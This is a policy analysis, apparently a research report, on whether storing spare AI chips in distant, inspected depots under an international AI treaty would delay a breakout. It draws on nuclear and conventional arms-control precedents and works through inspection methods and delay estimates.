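Moscow had also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons east of the Urals by the end of 1995, including 6,000 tanks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*, Russia missed that deadline, agreed in 1996 to finish by 2000, and did not finish destroying the tanks until June 2003. Equipment stored temporarily can evidently stay in storage for a long time.

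### Centrifuges next door

Iran's centrifuges are the closest of the three cases to AI chips. A centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium for reactor fuel or, at higher concentrations, for bombs. One machine does little by itself, so operators pipe many together into cascades. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, a cascade of the newer models had up to 174 machines.

The 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to disconnect about two-thirds of its centrifuges. Iran stored the surplus at Natanz, beside the working plant, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored it. The deal let Iran remove machines only to replace failed ones. Moving them back to the plant would have taken almost no time, so any restraint had to come from the monitoring and the consequences of being caught.

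The United States left the deal in 2018. The IAEA (2021) records that Iran ordered a halt to some of its commitments on May 8, 2019, and announced on January 5, 2020 that its program no longer faced any operational restrictions. The agency did not report a cascade of advanced centrifuges in the underground plant until November 11, 2020, ten months later. The deal had allowed only first-generation machines there (Iran Times, 2020). Storage was a short walk from the plant, so moving the machines does not explain the delay. Iran seems to have been deciding how far to go, and it also had to deal with an explosion and fire at Natanz in July 2020, which it called sabotage.

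Iran International's *IAEA: Iran Just Moved A Cascade Of Advanced Centrifuges Underground* reported that Iran had moved that cascade, the first of three, from an above-ground enrichment plant, so it did not come out of storage.

Installation then sped up. By April 21, 2021, the underground plant had six cascades with a total of up to 1,044 IR-2m centrifuges and two with a total of up to 348 IR-4s, both advanced models, according to IAEA figures reported in *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* (Murphy, 2021). The plant went from one advanced cascade to eight in about 23 weeks, or roughly one new cascade every three weeks and seven to eight machines a day.

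Some of these machines may have come from storage, but the reported figures do not give their origin, and at least some were transfers from the above-ground plant. The figures are best read as a rate of installation from all sources. On April 1 the agency had counted 696 IR-2ms and 174 IR-4s in use, the equivalent of five cascades, according to Murphy (2021). The count three weeks later was three cascades higher, but it covered installed machines, only some of which were running, so the difference should not be used to calculate a faster rate.

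Between those two reports, another explosion and a power cut damaged an unknown number of centrifuges at the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021), published in November, found that the number of IR-1 and IR-2m cascades enriching uranium had almost fully recovered. The repair therefore took up to seven months, at a site where spares had been stored under the deal. It is hard to tell whether that was slow without knowing how many machines broke or how much wiring and piping was damaged, but it suggests that having spares nearby did not make recovery quick.

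The monitoring of Iran's centrifuges was easier to remove than the centrifuges themselves. On February 15, 2021, Iran informed the IAEA in writing that it would stop the deal's additional transparency measures, including the agency's long-term presence, on February 23 (IAEA 2021). Inspectors could still count the cascades installed at Natanz, as their reports in April and November show. But in September, the Institute for Science and International Security quoted the agency's director general as saying that Iran was preventing inspectors from servicing their equipment and replacing its storage media. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring* warned that gaps in camera data at one facility would feed suspicions that Iran had diverted centrifuge components.

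Detection did not stop the installations either. Britain, France and Germany condemned the first underground cascade nine days after the agency reported it, and Iran went on to install seven more. The inspectors gave warning, but the governments they warned found no response that changed Iran's course. The United States had reimposed its sanctions after leaving the deal, so much of the pressure it might have applied after a violation was already in place.

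### Separating the delays

Transport adds its full travel time to a project only if crews have to wait for it. If trucks deliver faster than crews can install, only the first delivery delays the work, because the rest arrive while the crews are busy.

If Iran had kept all the machines for the seven later cascades in a depot 500 kilometers from Natanz, about eight hours away by truck, the first of them would have started perhaps a day late. The machines for the other six could have arrived during the following weeks, so installation would have taken about 162 days instead of 161. A depot 2,000 kilometers away might have added two or three days. Similarly, warheads for American submarines and silos could travel while the navy waited for the next boat or crews worked on the previous missile.

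For bomber weapons and Soviet tanks, by contrast, much of the work is moving them. A bomb can be loaded fairly quickly once it reaches the base, and a shortage of trucks or trains would slow the whole operation. Distance therefore delays rearmament most when the stored items are heavy or need special transport, and when little work remains after they arrive.

A long journey also makes equipment easier to detect, because satellites can see it on roads or railways. Iran's stored centrifuges never had to leave the site, so the agency needed cameras and inspectors to know whether anyone had touched them. But American analysts lost count during the Soviet transfer, even though the equipment travelled a long way in plain view. A notice requirement like Europe's partly solves this problem, because a large movement without 42 days' notice is a violation whatever the exact number of tanks.

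These cases can't show how much a storage rule slowed rearmament, because none of them includes a comparison with the same country rearming without the rule. The treaties had almost no rules for warheads. In Europe, the largest stockpile was outside the area where the rule applied, and Iran dropped its obligations openly instead of trying to evade them. Three cases are also too few to average, especially since the estimates range from days to years for reasons particular to each weapon.

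Looking only at countries that rearmed or might have creates another problem. If a storage rule persuaded a government that it would be caught, and the government gave up the idea, there would be no rearmament to time. The cases studied would look the same whether such successes were common or nonexistent.

The American bomber force comes closest to a direct test of whether distance slows rearmament, because it keeps some weapons at its bases and others in New Mexico. The Federation of American Scientists expects loading the weapons at the bases to take days or weeks, and Knox expects moving the others to the bases to take weeks. These estimates are too rough to show how many days the journey adds.

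## What would a depot rule for AI chips require, and how could it be checked?

The closest published text to a depot rule is Article V of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Article V would gather chips together, whereas START I kept missiles and launchers apart. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than people until someone knows how to do it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and have inspectors monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce these limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are.

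### What the draft treaty would require

Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues exempt smaller sets because they calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. The memory limit matters for older chips. It takes 51 A100s to exceed the computing capacity of 16 H100s, but the larger-memory version of the A100 has as much memory as an H100, so 17 of those would be a covered cluster.

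Each country would have 120 days to find its covered clusters and bring them into facilities it had declared to a new international body. By the same deadline, it would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

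The 120 days look optimistic. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and all those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for clusters of 16 to 100.

Broken, surplus and retired chips would count as working chips until inspectors had certified their destruction. START I similarly counted a missile on a maintenance stand as if it were still in its silo. Without such a clause, an owner could write off 50,000 A100s and still keep them. Article VI would also have inspectors track new chips from the factory through installation in a declared cluster, and let the coalition cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

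The draft is not entirely clear about whether Article V covers boxed chips. Its definition counts chips in the same place as a cluster, even if they are not connected, and gives three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example. A warehouse with three boxed servers of this kind would therefore qualify. But the notes to Article V describe clusters as sets of "interconnected" chips, which boxed chips are not. The broader reading is probably intended, because it matches the definition and fits better with the clause on surplus chips.

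On that reading, stored and installed chips face the same rule. An owner could keep 100,000 crated chips beside a hall of empty powered slots if it declared the site and let inspectors monitor it. This gap matters less than it would under a cap on installed chips, because the draft limits what people do with chips. If inspectors monitor the work of every running chip, unpacking more crates gains the owner little until it expels the inspectors.

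Other researchers have written much about tracking chips but very little about where spare ones should be stored. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a registry of advanced chips, followed by chain-of-custody records and random audits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds surprise inspections for hidden or diverted chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry covering a chip's whole life to the accounts inspectors keep of nuclear material. Under schemes like these, a crated chip would still be recorded, but its owner could apparently store it anywhere as long as the record was correct.

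### Gathering chips together or keeping them apart

Scher and colleagues want chips kept in a small number of places so that inspectors can watch them and other countries can disable them if one country tries to break out of the agreement. Their draft lets the international body demand further consolidation if there are too many sites to monitor. They also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

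START I combined a small number of sites with distance from the launchers. (Scher and colleagues cite START I's rule keeping missiles away from space-launch facilities as a precedent for consolidation. It is an odd choice, since that rule separated things.)

The main argument for storing spare chips away from data centers is warning time. Trucks leaving a normally quiet depot are a clearer signal than activity at a data center, where staff move equipment all the time. Inspections should be easier to negotiate too, because a depot has no running models or customer data for the owner to protect.

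Separation puts more chips in transit, where they are harder to watch than in a building. It could also make a breakout harder to stop by force. A data center stops working when it loses power, and Scher and colleagues think other countries could probably shut one down without much collateral damage. A warehouse doesn't need power, so other countries would have to seize or destroy the chips.

The better choice depends on what the treaty limits. Consolidation makes sense under Scher and colleagues' draft, where inspectors would have continuous access to the chips in use. Under a cap on installed chips, with lighter inspection inside data centers, crates of spare chips stored next to empty slots are the bigger weakness, so separation looks better. A treaty could also do both, as START I did for missiles. It would allow only a few depots and require all of them to be far from data centers.

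### A model depot rule

The rule below is an illustration and comes from no treaty or published proposal. It assumes a treaty separately caps the number of installed chips. The figures are round numbers, some borrowed from existing texts, and negotiators might reasonably choose others.

| Clause | Model rule | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sites | Stored chips only at declared depots, factories, repair plants and destruction sites, apart from the on-site allowance | START I and New START's list of ten types of site |
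| Distance | Depots at least 100 km from any data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents | START I's 100 km |
| Power and cooling | A grid connection of at most 200 kilowatts, with no generators and no cooling for computers | None in the START treaties |
| Separate parts | No empty racks at a depot, and no switches for connecting servers | START I's separate storage of spare missiles and mobile launchers |
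| On-site allowance | A small percentage of a data center's installed chips | START I's limits on spares at land bases |
| Transit | At most 30 days between permitted sites, or from a permitted site to a powered slot | 30 days in START I and New START |
| Notice | 14 days before moving more than 16 H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues' draft, which covers all transfers |
| Number of depots | At most 20 per country | START I's limit of 50 storage and repair sites |

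The rule exempts stocks of up to 16 H100-equivalents, so a university with two spare servers would not need a depot. Someone could try to evade the rule by splitting up a large stock, but 50,000 H100s would need 3,125 separate sites. Scher and colleagues' draft bans splitting clusters to avoid its requirements, and a depot rule would need the same ban.

The distance clause would be harder to apply to chips than to missiles, because large data centers are often near cities. Singapore is about 50 kilometers across, so one large data center there would rule out a depot anywhere in the country. Small states would need a shorter distance or a depot abroad.

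The power limit is the easiest clause to check. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, a 200-kilowatt connection could run at most 20 servers, or 160 chips, even if they used all the power. Running 50,000 H100s would take about 63 megawatts before cooling, more than 300 times the limit. Inspectors could read the depot's meter, and satellite images would probably show a new power line big enough to supply that much.

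The clause on storing parts separately borrows from the Soviet promise not to store tanks and guns in sets for military formations. A depot holding servers, racks and switches would have most of the parts needed to assemble a data center. But the clause can't require owners to separate every component, because eight H100s usually share a circuit board with the switches that link them, and taking the board apart could ruin it. The model rule therefore lets servers stay whole and bans from the depot only the equipment that connects one server to another. For systems that wire 72 accelerators together in a rack, the owner would have to remove the switches and store them elsewhere. The clause mainly makes it harder to turn the depot itself into a data center. It would do little to slow an owner whose data center already had racks and switches waiting.

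The transit clause is likely to cause operators the most trouble. It gives them 30 days to get a chip into a powered slot or to another permitted site, so they could not leave new racks in an unpowered hall for months and call them in transit. Chips that arrived early would have to stay in a depot until their slots were ready.

The table gives no figure for the on-site allowance, because the right size depends on how often chips fail.

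### How inspectors would check a depot

Suppose a depot holds 50,000 H100s in 6,250 servers, each in its own crate. When a server arrives, inspectors compare its chips' serial numbers with the register. Manufacturers often burn these numbers into the chips, where inspectors can read them physically or digitally, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for chip inspections. The inspectors then close the crate with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it since.

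Seals save time on later visits, because an inspector can check that a seal is intact instead of unpacking the server. The number of crates should be manageable. Scher and colleagues quote the IAEA as saying it has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities around the world.

Cameras suit a depot because very little should happen there between deliveries. The main worry is that the owner could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend cameras that prove their identity with a cryptographic certificate, each placed in view of another camera. They also suggest adding laser scanners, as some nuclear inspectors do, to detect movement around stored items. A cheat would then have to fool several systems at once.

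Inspectors could also monitor the gate. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving certain factories that were large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much easier to carry, since an eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and fits in a van. But 1,000 H100s in their servers weigh about 16 tonnes, a full truckload. Gate checks should catch anyone emptying a depot, but could miss a thief who carried out bare chips a few at a time.

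Random sampling would let inspectors test the register without opening every crate. If 2 percent of the chips are missing, or 1,000 of the 50,000, each random check has a 98 percent chance of finding the chip where it should be. The chance that 150 checks all do so is 0.98^150, or about 5 percent. The inspectors would thus have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The number of checks needed is

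n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

where q is the share of chips missing and p is the desired chance of finding a gap. For q = 0.02 and p = 0.95, n comes to 149.

This result depends far more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the depot. The same 150 checks would work about as well on 500,000 chips, although 2 percent missing would then mean 10,000 chips. If only 0.1 percent were missing, 150 checks would have a 14 percent chance of finding a gap, and it would take about 3,000 checks to raise that chance to 95 percent. In the 50,000-chip depot, though, 0.1 percent is only 50 chips, which would add little to a cluster of 100,000.

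Sampling is less reliable if inspectors check many chips in only a few servers. They might open 19 servers and read the serial numbers of all eight chips in each, checking 152 chips. But if the owner has removed whole servers, those count as only 19 independent checks, and the chance of finding a gap falls to 32 percent. Inspectors should instead pick 150 servers at random and check every chip inside, in case the owner has taken one chip from each of many servers.

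A missing chip does not prove cheating, because the record may be wrong. If honest clerical errors affect 0.5 percent of records, 150 checks have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one error. The treaty would therefore need a procedure for finding out what happened. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving to focused investigations and more intrusive monitoring if necessary.

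### Fake servers in a warehouse

A recent smuggling case suggests how someone might defeat these checks. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to send AI servers to China in violation of export controls (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). A Southeast Asian company had supposedly bought the servers and was storing them in a warehouse. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants filled the warehouse with thousands of replicas (Fortune, 2026).

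*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) says the indictment alleges that the defendants used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, then moved them to fake servers to prepare for a Commerce Department check in December 2025. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A broker has pleaded guilty and Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

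If the allegations are true, reading labels is a poor way to verify what a depot holds. Prosecutors also say that surveillance cameras filmed the relabeling. Such footage would be far more useful for enforcing a depot rule if it went straight to the inspectors.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works and, for stronger proof, verifying the identity of a powered-on chip. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which lets a real chip answer a challenge that a replica can't. But chips in a depot are switched off, so they would have to be switched on for this test. Location checks that measure how long a chip takes to answer a distant server don't work in a depot either, because they require the chip to be installed and connected to a network.

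A small test bench at the depot would solve most of this. Running one server at a time would stay well within the model rule's power limit. If each test took half an hour, which is a guess, checking 150 servers would take 75 hours on one bench or 15 hours on five. The inspectors would need to control the benches and keep them off outside networks.

Another option is to test the chips elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would give an owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver a particular chip to an American embassy or similar office. Shavit suggests transporting chips to a neutral inspection site. Either should be less disruptive for stored chips than for installed ones, because nobody has to interrupt a running job.

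The cryptographic check could still fail. Baker and colleagues describe the record of hardware security features as mixed at best, and researchers with small budgets have broken such features in leading companies' products. A government might extract the keys from real chips and put them into fakes. A speed test would help, because a fake that performed like an H100 would have to contain hardware worth about as much as an H100.

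### Stored chips against running chips

Even with these complications, showing that a chip is in storage is much easier than showing what a running chip is computing. The inspector only has to confirm that the right chip is there and has no power. A running H100 draws up to about 700 watts, but an inspector can't tell from its power draw alone whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

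Inspecting chips in use takes more work than inspecting chips in a depot, where most of the job is checking serial numbers. Under Shavit's proposal, chips in use would save snapshots of the model in their memory at random times, and the owner would keep records of each training run. After checking a chip's serial number, inspectors would match the snapshots to those records and repeat parts of the training to confirm that the records were genuine. They would also examine the chip for signs of tampering with its logging system.

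Baker and colleagues discuss several other ways to monitor running chips, including devices that record network traffic and sensors that measure power use. All of the technical approaches have unsolved problems. They also have to protect the owner's models, data and code. Stored chips need not contain any of these if the owner first removes the storage drives.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think inspectors with site access could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but would find it difficult to verify that known chips are not being used for a large training run. Article VII of the later draft treaty, which Scher also worked on, therefore requires owners to switch chips off when inspectors cannot adequately verify their use. Inspectors would then only need to confirm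 that the chips stayed off.

### What inspectors could still miss

To enforce a depot rule, inspectors have to check the depots and also confirm that data centers hold no more spares than the on-site allowance permits. The second task means searching very large buildings full of similar-looking servers, whose owners have good reasons to restrict access. For example, an operator might keep extra accelerators in cabinets labeled as ordinary data storage.

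Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing an IAEA practice in which inspectors check a facility's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. This would help with new data centers, but many existing ones were built without such inspections. Inspectors would need to search those more thoroughly or accept some uncertainty about what is inside.

More fundamentally, even a very large sample cannot reveal chips that the owner never declared, because inspectors choose what to check from the register.

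An owner could remove chips the day after an inspection, and if inspectors came only every 90 days, they might not find out for almost three months. Cameras and gate monitoring are supposed to cover that interval, but they work only while the owner cooperates, as the IAEA found in Iran. A government that decided to break out openly could disconnect the cameras and truck the chips away. Inspectors would soon know that something was wrong, but they might be unable to count the chips being removed.

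## How much time would a depot add to building an AI cluster?

An owner who trucks 100,000 chips out of a depot still has to install them before they can train anything. If a finished hall is waiting and the depot can load trucks faster than crews can install chips, the depot delays the cluster only by the time the first truck takes to arrive, perhaps two days. A depot that empties slowly could add months, but slow emptying is hard to enforce once the owner has stopped obeying the rules.

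### From the shelf to a training run

If the chips are H100s in eight-chip servers, each truck carries about 1,000 of them. If loading and unloading take two hours each (a guess) and the truck averages 60 kilometers an hour, a depot at the model rule's minimum distance of 100 kilometers could deliver its first chips in under six hours. From 1,000 kilometers away, the first delivery would take about 21 hours. The examples below allow two days, which leaves time for a driver to rest or for a longer route.

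At the data center, crews put the servers into racks, connect power, cooling and network cables, and test the result. Cloud companies call this interval "dock-to-live", and according to BTW Media it also includes software acceptance. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that it had cut this time by nearly 50 percent in a year in its largest regions, but it did not say how many days that saved. As installation gets faster, transport becomes a larger share of the total time.

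Newer systems come more fully assembled but need more cooling. Nvidia's GB300 rack arrives with 72 accelerators wired together. Microsoft puts the rack's heat output at about 136 kilowatts, the same as 13 or 14 H100 servers. It cools the chips with liquid piped directly to them. In a hall designed for air cooling, each rack needs an extra heat exchanger.

A powered slot therefore suits only some chips, much as a START I launcher could fire only its own type of missile. Someone planning a quick upload would have to match the stored chips to the empty hall. Cloud companies already plan this way for commercial reasons. In January 2026, Microsoft wrote that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, would "slot directly into infrastructure" that Microsoft had designed for those systems' power and cooling needs.

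### Building the hall takes longer than filling it

The best-known fast build is Colossus, the cluster of 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported Musk's announcement that it had taken 122 days "from start to finish". NVIDIA (2024) gave the same figure and said training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. If training started at the end of the 122 days, the first rack reached the floor after about 103 days.

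The cluster would have taken longer than 103 days to build on an empty field. *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by the data-center contractor Introl, notes that xAI used a former appliance factory, so the walls and roof were already there, although *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the cluster as built from scratch. NVIDIA says that systems of this size typically take many months to years.

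The 19 days are harder to interpret, because NVIDIA does not say how many chips were in place when training began. Crews had installed about 5,300 chips a day if all 100,000 were in place, but only about 530 a day if a tenth were. Introl reports that xAI doubled the cluster in another 92 days, or roughly 1,100 chips a day. That period probably included work on power and cooling, so crews may have installed chips faster once the slots were ready.

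Larger and newer projects have taken longer overall. When Microsoft unveiled its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in September 2025, it said the project was in its final phase. The site was designed for hundreds of thousands of GB200s, the generation before the GB300. Microsoft told investors that the site came online in April 2026, about seven months after that announcement and six weeks ahead of schedule, although The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) noted that the company had not clarified whether the site was running any workloads yet.

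A depot would add no time to a build like that, because the chips could travel while electricians were still working and arrive before the slots were ready. It would add time only if a finished hall were already standing empty.

Nvidia is trying to move more of the work from the data hall to the factory. In October 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described the DSX POD, a design in which manufacturers install racks in containers at the factory, test the complete unit and ship it. Each container holds seven racks of 72 accelerators, and the company says the design cuts deployment on a prepared site from about six months to two weeks, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026). LeMagIT's *DSX Pod* (2026) gives a similar figure, under two weeks. The two-week figure is the seller's claim about a product that had just been launched. Prefabricated data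 centers already existed, and Chang's *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories* (2026) compares the design with earlier ones from Microsoft and Amazon.

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 199 of these containers. The owner would still have to lay foundations and bring in power and outside connections, but could do so openly and well in advance, because an empty concrete pad with a large power line breaks no storage rule. Keeping finished containers in a depot would come close to storing powered slots along with the chips. The model rule would keep these containers out, because it bans depots from holding the switches that connect servers.

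### The delay formula

For a finished hall, a simple formula gives the approximate time needed:

finish time ≈ first arrival + the longer of total shipping time and total installation time + commissioning

Commissioning means the final tests of the assembled cluster. Trucks keep arriving while crews work, so the formula counts only the longer of the two middle terms.

Suppose an owner wants to install 100,000 chips from a depot. The first truck arrives after two days, the depot ships 10,000 chips a day, crews install 5,000 a day, and commissioning takes 14 days. The ten days of shipping overlap with the 20 days of installation, so the cluster is ready after 2 + 20 + 14 = 36 days. With the chips already on site, it would be ready after 34.

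If the depot can release only 1,000 chips a day, shipping takes 100 days and crews spend most of their time waiting. The total rises to 2 + 100 + 14 = 116 days. The depot has added 82 days, and distance accounts for only two of them.

In general, the depot adds the time until the first chips arrive, plus however much longer it takes to ship the chips than to install them. Moving the depot another 1,000 kilometers away would add less than a day of driving. Halving the release rate from 10,000 to 5,000 chips a day would add no time, because chips would still arrive as fast as crews could install them.

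The installation rate is the assumption most worth checking against real projects. In May 2025, Nvidia said that major hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, were "each" deploying nearly 1,000 racks, or 72,000 chips, a week (quoted in Tunguz 2025). CIO Dive read the 72,000 as their combined total. That reading is more plausible, because Nvidia said that August that it was producing about 1,000 racks a week, and four companies installing 1,000 each would have needed four times that output.

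On that reading, the largest cloud companies were together installing about 10,300 chips a day across many sites. The table applies the formula to this rate, the assumed 5,000 a day and the pace of xAI's expansion. All three cases keep two days for the first chips to arrive and 14 days for commissioning.

| Installation rate | Days with chips on site | Days with a depot releasing 10,000 a day | Days with a depot releasing 1,000 a day |
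|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,100 a day (Colossus's second 100,000 chips) | 106 | 108 | 116 |
| 5,000 a day (assumed) | 34 | 36 | 116 |
| About 10,300 a day (largest cloud companies together, 2025) | 24 | 26 | 116 |

A slow depot would hardly delay a slow installer. If an owner can install 1,100 chips a day, a depot that releases 1,000 a day would add only ten days compared with keeping the chips on site. The same depot would add 92 days for the fastest installer.

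The assumed 5,000 chips a day is fast for one site. Microsoft said in July 2026 that it had added about a gigawatt of capacity in a quarter. At 136 kilowatts for every 72 chips, and ignoring cooling, a gigawatt could run about 530,000 GB300s, or 5,800 for each day of the quarter. But Microsoft's new capacity was spread over many locations, and some of the power must have gone to other equipment. Colossus may have matched the assumed pace with its first 100,000 chips, but only if nearly all of them were in place after 19 days.

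Commissioning time is the least certain part of the estimate. Colossus started training 19 days after its first rack arrived, including installation, so 14 days for testing alone may be too long. But xAI had Nvidia's help and was unusually willing to hurry. A longer or shorter commissioning period would change every total in the table but not the time the depot adds.

### What would stop a depot from emptying quickly?

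If a treaty capped depot releases at 1,000 chips a day, an owner who obeyed would take 116 days to build the cluster. An owner willing to build an illegal cluster couldn't be relied on to obey the cap, so a physical constraint would have to enforce it.

Keeping spare chips in an ordinary warehouse would do little to slow the rebuilding of a cluster. Moving out 5,000 H100s a day would take five truckloads. At two hours a truck, one loading dock could fill them in ten hours. If each truck needed four days for a round trip, the owner would need 20 trucks. Servers travel in ordinary freight trucks, which are much easier to find than the special vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

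Spreading the chips among many depots lets them leave storage faster. If an owner divided 100,000 chips equally among the 20 depots that the model rule allows, each depot would hold five truckloads. Even if only one truck left each depot per day, all the chips would be on the road within five days. Fewer depots would slow a breakout and make inspection easier.

A treaty could require owners to store servers partly dismantled. Suppose reassembling each one takes four hours of skilled work, or 50,000 hours for 12,500 servers. Fifty technicians working ten hours a day could finish 125 servers, or 1,000 chips, per day, the same rate as the slow depot in the example. Five hundred technicians could finish 10,000 chips a day, and the delay would fall back to about two days. A large cloud company or a government could probably find 500 technicians, especially if it had months to plan.

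A site that is physically slow to empty might be more reliable. An old mine with a single hoist that lifted five eight-chip servers an hour would release at most 960 chips a day. The owner could add a second hoist, but that would take time and might attract attention. But a mine is an awkward place to keep delicate electronics worth billions of dollars, and legitimate withdrawals would be just as slow.

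The strongest physical limit on rebuilding is a depot hosted and guarded by a third country, because an owner who wanted the chips back without permission would have to take them by force. Storing only an essential part abroad, such as the switches that join the chips in a 72-accelerator rack, would be cheaper but weaker, because the owner might have hidden spares in the empty hall. Both the United States and China would find it hard to leave a strategic reserve of chips under another country's control.

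A legal cap on shipments would not cause any delay by itself, but it could still give inspectors warning. If a depot may send out only one truck a day, inspectors can tell that a second truck is a violation without opening it.

### How much training fits into the delay

Whether two days or 82 days matter depends on how much computing the finished cluster could do in that time. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, the cluster would need 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, but only about seven hours to perform 10^24, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

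The depot's two days in transit are a small part of the wait, because the owner also spends 34 days on installation and testing. They are still longer than the cluster would need to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, which the cluster could perform in 28 hours.

Newer chips shorten the training further. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*, a GB300 rack performs 0.36 billion billion 8-bit training operations a second, or 5 quadrillion per chip. Chips usually run 16-bit operations at half the 8-bit speed, so each one matches about 2.5 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 would finish a 10^24 run in less than three hours and a 10^26 run in under 12 days. The newer chips are also easier to ship, since about 40,000 of them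 match 100,000 H100s.

A training run of 10^26 operations is no longer small by leading developers' standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on the progress of the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). They include some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that some used far less (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

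backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. The post noted that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, so there is no large hidden stage to add. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a statement about "most" models leaves room for Anthropic's strongest to have used more. The figure presumably also leaves out the experiments that came before each final run, and a violator starting without Anthropic's algorithms would need many of those. Still, if good models take fewer operations each year, a delay measured in the time to assemble 100,000 chips describes a target that a violator may not need to reach.

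An owner wouldn't have to wait for the full cluster to start training either. NVIDIA (2026) describes builders validating a network and cluster in stages, and a training job can stop and then restart from a saved copy of the model on more chips. Suppose each day's delivery of chips goes through its own 14 days of tests and then joins the job. If a depot ships 10,000 chips a day and crews install 5,000, the first batch starts work on day 17. The 10^24 run needs about 29,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day). The batches supply 5,000 chip-days on the first day, 10,000 on the second and 15,000 on the third, so the run ends on day 20, 16 days before the cluster is complete.

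The same method gives the day on which longer runs would end:

| Size of training run | Chips on site | Depot releasing 10,000 a day | Depot releasing 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | Day 18 | Day 20 | Day 24 |
| 10^25 operations | Day 25 | Day 27 | Day 41 |
| 10^26 operations | Day 54 | Day 56 | Day 93 |

The slow depot delays a complete cluster by 82 days. It delays a 10^24 training run by only six days, because the owner can finish the run with the first few thousand chips, and a 10^26 run by 39 days. A slow depot therefore protects best against very large training runs and does little to enforce a low limit such as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

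These figures somewhat overstate how well a violator would do. Restarting a job every day wastes time, and a model designed for 5,000 chips may not use 50,000 efficiently. The violator might also prefer to wait for the whole cluster, because a small job that fails its early tests can reveal the plan without producing anything of value.

### Warning time

The warning time that a depot adds depends on what other countries can see, and on which event they are trying to prevent.

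The earliest signal would come from the depot's gate. The model rule requires notice of any large movement, so inspectors watching the gate would recognize an unannounced truckload as a violation the same day. If the owner cut the cameras first, the signal would be less clear, because cameras also fail by accident. Governments would probably spend a day or two asking what had happened.

Satellites could provide a check that the owner doesn't control. If one photographs the depot every day and has a 50 percent chance of a clear sky each time, the chance that clouds hide all five days of a five-day loading is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. Loading at night or under a roof would be harder to detect. Radar satellites can image the depot through cloud, but neither radar nor photographs can show what the trucks carry.

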